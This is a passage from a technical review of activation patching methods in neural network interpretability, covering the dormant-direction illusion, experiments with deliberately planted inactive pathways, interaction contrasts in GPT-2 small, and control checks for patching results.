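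The term is small when the two vectors are close together and point in the same direction. In the 7-billion-parameter model, giving it a small weight reduced the earth mover's distance without making the interventions less accurate.

DAS was trained on a synthetic task with ten classes, using either its usual loss or a version of the new loss that covers only the directions that matter to the output. The new loss cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Its interventions also worked better on classes outside the training set.

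The loss penalises harmless and harmful divergence alike, and a small divergence can still activate a hidden unit. The loss also requires an intervention with trainable parameters. Ordinary restoration has none because it copies a fixed activation, so robustness researchers can use the distance measure to quantify divergence but can't use the loss to reduce it.

### Waking a dormant direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that patching along a single direction can appear to find a mediator where there is none. A version of their toy network has a component with two neurons, h₁ and h₂, and a bypass that carries the input x straight to the output:

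output = x + 2h₂

The first neuron copies the input, so h₁ = x, but no later part of the network uses it. The second is dormant, meaning it is 0 on every input but would affect the output if it changed.

Let x be 1 on the clean input and −1 on the perturbed one. The component's state is (1, 0) in the clean run and (−1, 0) in the perturbed run. Restoring either neuron or both leaves the output at −1, so none of the perturbation's effect on the output passes through the component.

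Now suppose the experimenter restores only the direction (1, 1). This sets h₁ + h₂ to its clean value of 1 and leaves h₁ − h₂ at its perturbed value of −1. The only state that satisfies both conditions is (0, 1). The dormant neuron is now at 1, and the output is −1 + 2 = 1, the same as the clean output. The restored component therefore gets a recovery score of 1, although it plays no part in the normal computation.

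The conditions for this are common. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but only 768 output dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in one of these MLPs that seemed to encode which of two names came first. They measured how far each patch shifted the model's preference from the right name towards the wrong one, on a scale where a value above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

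| Patch | Whole component | Trained direction | Same direction without its ineffective part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Removing the part of each direction that cannot influence later computation leaves the residual stream direction with nearly all of its effect but eliminates most of the MLP direction's effect. Patching the whole MLP has no effect.

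This may also explain why the success of fact editing depends so little on where a fact appears to be stored. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to the kind of weight edit that ROME makes. An edit could therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that does not store the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. In the original toy network, the direct route is a third neuron in the same layer. Removing the ineffective part of that neuron's direction leaves only 20% of its effect, so the test rejects the one neuron that carries the signal. They also point out that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as finding nothing.

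Wu and colleagues are right that the removal test can reject a genuine mediator. But their objection doesn't explain the contrast with the whole MLP. If part of a component seems to carry an effect that the whole component doesn't, the experimenter should find out why before calling that part a mediator.

Patching a single neuron can also put the network in a state it never normally reaches. Grant and colleagues describe a layer in which two neurons always cancel each other, so neither normally affects the answer. Patching only one of them removes the cancellation and can reverse the answer. They think exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, but the example is a reason to compare the effect of patching a small set of neurons with the effect of patching the whole layer.

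### Hidden pathways planted on purpose

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful interventions used an abnormal pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by planting abnormal pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The planted pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off after an intervention to see whether its success had depended on them.

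In a pronoun task, the distance between a patched activation and the nearest natural ones was a poor way to identify successes that depended on a planted pathway. It scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The patched activations in those successes were often closer to natural ones than those in genuine successes, perhaps because a small change to the activation can be enough to change the answer through a planted pathway.

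A better test is to repeat the intervention while confining each later MLP neuron to its range in natural runs with the same answer, then measure how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. In Liu and Chen's experiments, this score was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. It fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unnatural.

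They then applied the test to unmodified models. Out-of-range activity was decisive in at most 0.8% of the successes from standard interventions, and in none of those from copying a whole activation. This is only partly reassuring about restoration and injection. In the models with planted pathways, the test caught 80 to 94% of the cases with out-of-range neurons but at most 2.6% of the others. The tasks also involved grammar, pronouns and names, and their inputs contained no noise or typing errors.

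Optimised interventions deserve more suspicion. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range, 81 to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly through those pathways. The trained edits described earlier, which made a model more truthful even at randomly chosen heads, may have worked partly through similar pathways.

### Does an effect carry over to other surroundings?

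An effect that stays the same when its surroundings change is less likely to be a product of one unusual mixture of activations. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) tests for this stability with the four-point transport contrast on the name task in GPT-2 small, where S-inhibition heads steer the later name mover heads away from the repeated name.

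Patching one head at a time supplies two kinds of run. In one, the experimenter replaces the name mover's output and leaves the S-inhibition head alone. In the other, the experimenter replaces the S-inhibition head's output and lets the name mover respond. The contrast requires two runs that this procedure omits, one with the S-inhibition head changed and the name mover held at its clean output, and one with both outputs replaced. Suppose the four outputs are as follows:

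| S-inhibition head | Name mover | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 3.0 |
| Clean | Replaced | 2.5 |
| Replaced | Held clean | 2.0 |
| Replaced | Replaced | 1.6 |

Replacing the name mover's output lowers the logit difference by 0.5 when the S-inhibition head is clean and by 0.4 when it has changed. The contrast is the difference between these two effects:

(1.6 − 2.0) − (2.5 − 3.0) = 0.1

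A contrast of zero means that the name mover's effect carries over exactly.

The missing runs matter because different mechanisms can produce the same results in every run that changes one head at a time. Those runs would not reveal an extra term in the network's formula that is zero in all of them. Kadu and colleagues also tried to predict the contrast by fitting a cubic formula to the single-head runs. The typical error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for guessing zero.

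They measured the contrast in 31 combinations of head pair and prompt, using 256 pairs of replacement outputs for each. In the median combination, changing the S-inhibition head altered the name mover's effect by 2.62% of its typical size (a root mean square over the 256 pairs). The largest deviation for any single pair in a combination had a median of 17.4% across the 31 combinations.

Kadu and colleagues then repeated the experiment on 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates, using criteria they had fixed in advance. The contrast had to stay below 0.10 logits, and below 1% of the full range of the name mover's effect, in at least seven templates. It met both criteria in all eight. The range was typically about 6.5 times the typical effect, so the 1% limit is equivalent to roughly 6.5% of the typical effect, the scale used for the 2.62% figure.

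They had also planned to check whether the contrast was larger than it was for early heads with no known role in the task. Most of those heads' contrasts were too close to numerical noise to resolve the comparison. Under their own rules, the overall finding was therefore exploratory.

The small contrast is compatible with the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found for the same name movers, because Kadu and colleagues changed only one other head, whereas a new prompt changes everything around the name mover at once. Kadu and colleagues also forced the name mover's output, so they didn't test how S-inhibition heads alter it.

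In a robustness study, the surroundings should be the component's entire bypass. If the replacement values come from the perturbed run, the four runs are the clean run, the perturbed run, restoration and injection, and the contrast equals the interaction defined earlier. An experimenter who has patched in both directions has therefore already measured this contrast.

### Familiar and unfamiliar states under perturbation

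In most patching experiments on language models, both prompts are ordinary sentences. In a robustness experiment, the perturbed input may be unlike anything in the training data. Restoration would then start from an unfamiliar state and move part of the network towards a familiar one, while injection would do the reverse. None of these studies tests this difference, so what follows is reasoning rather than an experimental finding.

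Distance from the clean run's residual stream can serve as a rough measure of unfamiliarity. If fog shifts a component's output by 4 and its bypass by 6 in the same direction, the perturbed stream is 10 from the clean one. Restoration reduces this distance to 6, while injection raises it from 0 to 4. Restoration therefore moves the stream towards familiar states but still leaves it further from them than injection does.

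Restoring a component moves the stream further from its clean state if the component counteracts the perturbation. Suppose the fog shifts the bypass by 10 and the component by −4. The perturbed stream is then 6 from the clean one, and restoring the component increases the distance to 10. A protective component's negative recovery score might therefore partly reflect how unusual the new state is.

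This suggests another explanation for the result of the land-cover test, in which Singh and Krishna found that injection into the first MLP caused much more harm than restoration there removed. The later layers may handle a speckled MLP output badly when the rest of the stream is clean, a combination that neither clean nor speckled images produce. If so, injection would overstate the harm the MLP does on real speckled images.

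Robust training changes which states a network has been trained on. Training on foggy images covers both clean and foggy states, but it may not cover any mixture of the two. Weight transplants have a related problem, since a new layer may not be compatible with the layers around it.

This objection applies differently to adversarial attacks. An attack searches for inputs that break the network, and those inputs may activate a pathway that ordinary images never use. If so, a researcher explaining the attack's success should study that pathway, because the network uses it under attack. The natural ranges in Liu and Chen's test would therefore have to include activations from both clean and attacked images.

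### Checks and what they rule out

Defenders of patching can reply that a result is more trustworthy if partial interventions change the output smoothly, activations from mismatched inputs don't produce the effect, and restoring clean activations gives results consistent with injecting perturbed ones. Each check rules out a different alternative explanation.

A partial intervention moves the component a fraction α of the way to its clean value:

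M(α) = M(a′) + α(M(a) − M(a′))

If the output improves steadily as α rises from 0 to 1, the result doesn't depend on a hidden unit that switches on abruptly. A sudden jump is a reason to investigate further, although normal mechanisms can also have thresholds. The output should be measured by a logit difference rather than accuracy.

Patching from a wrong donor tests whether any similar disturbance would have worked. The wrong-scene control in the radar study ruled this out, along with the possibility that activations only had to look clean. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) used a graded version of this test on school mathematics problems. It took about 65,000 patches that had worked in a Llama model and rotated each donor activation away from its original direction while keeping its length. The success rate fell steadily as the rotation increased,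 reaching 20.7% when the direction was random. About a fifth of the successes therefore needed no particular content, so 20.7% is a more useful baseline than zero.

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) uses another kind of wrong donor, a second failed run. It compares patching from this donor with patching from a correct run to correct a false answer. For noisy inputs, the equivalent donor would be the same image with a different random sample of noise. If that donor helps as much as the clean image, the benefit doesn't come from clean information.

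If restoration and injection agree, the effect is not limited to one of the two mixtures. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because ordinary backups and dependencies also cause it.

These checks make a result more credible but don't prove that the network normally uses the mechanism. The two-neuron example passes all of them. Restoring the direction (1, 1) by a fraction α raises the output by 2α, so the effect grows smoothly. A donor from another input with x = −1 has no effect. Restoration raises the output from −1 to 1, and injection lowers it from 1 to −1, so the two effects are equal in size. Fully restoring both neurons exposes the problem, because the output stays at −1.
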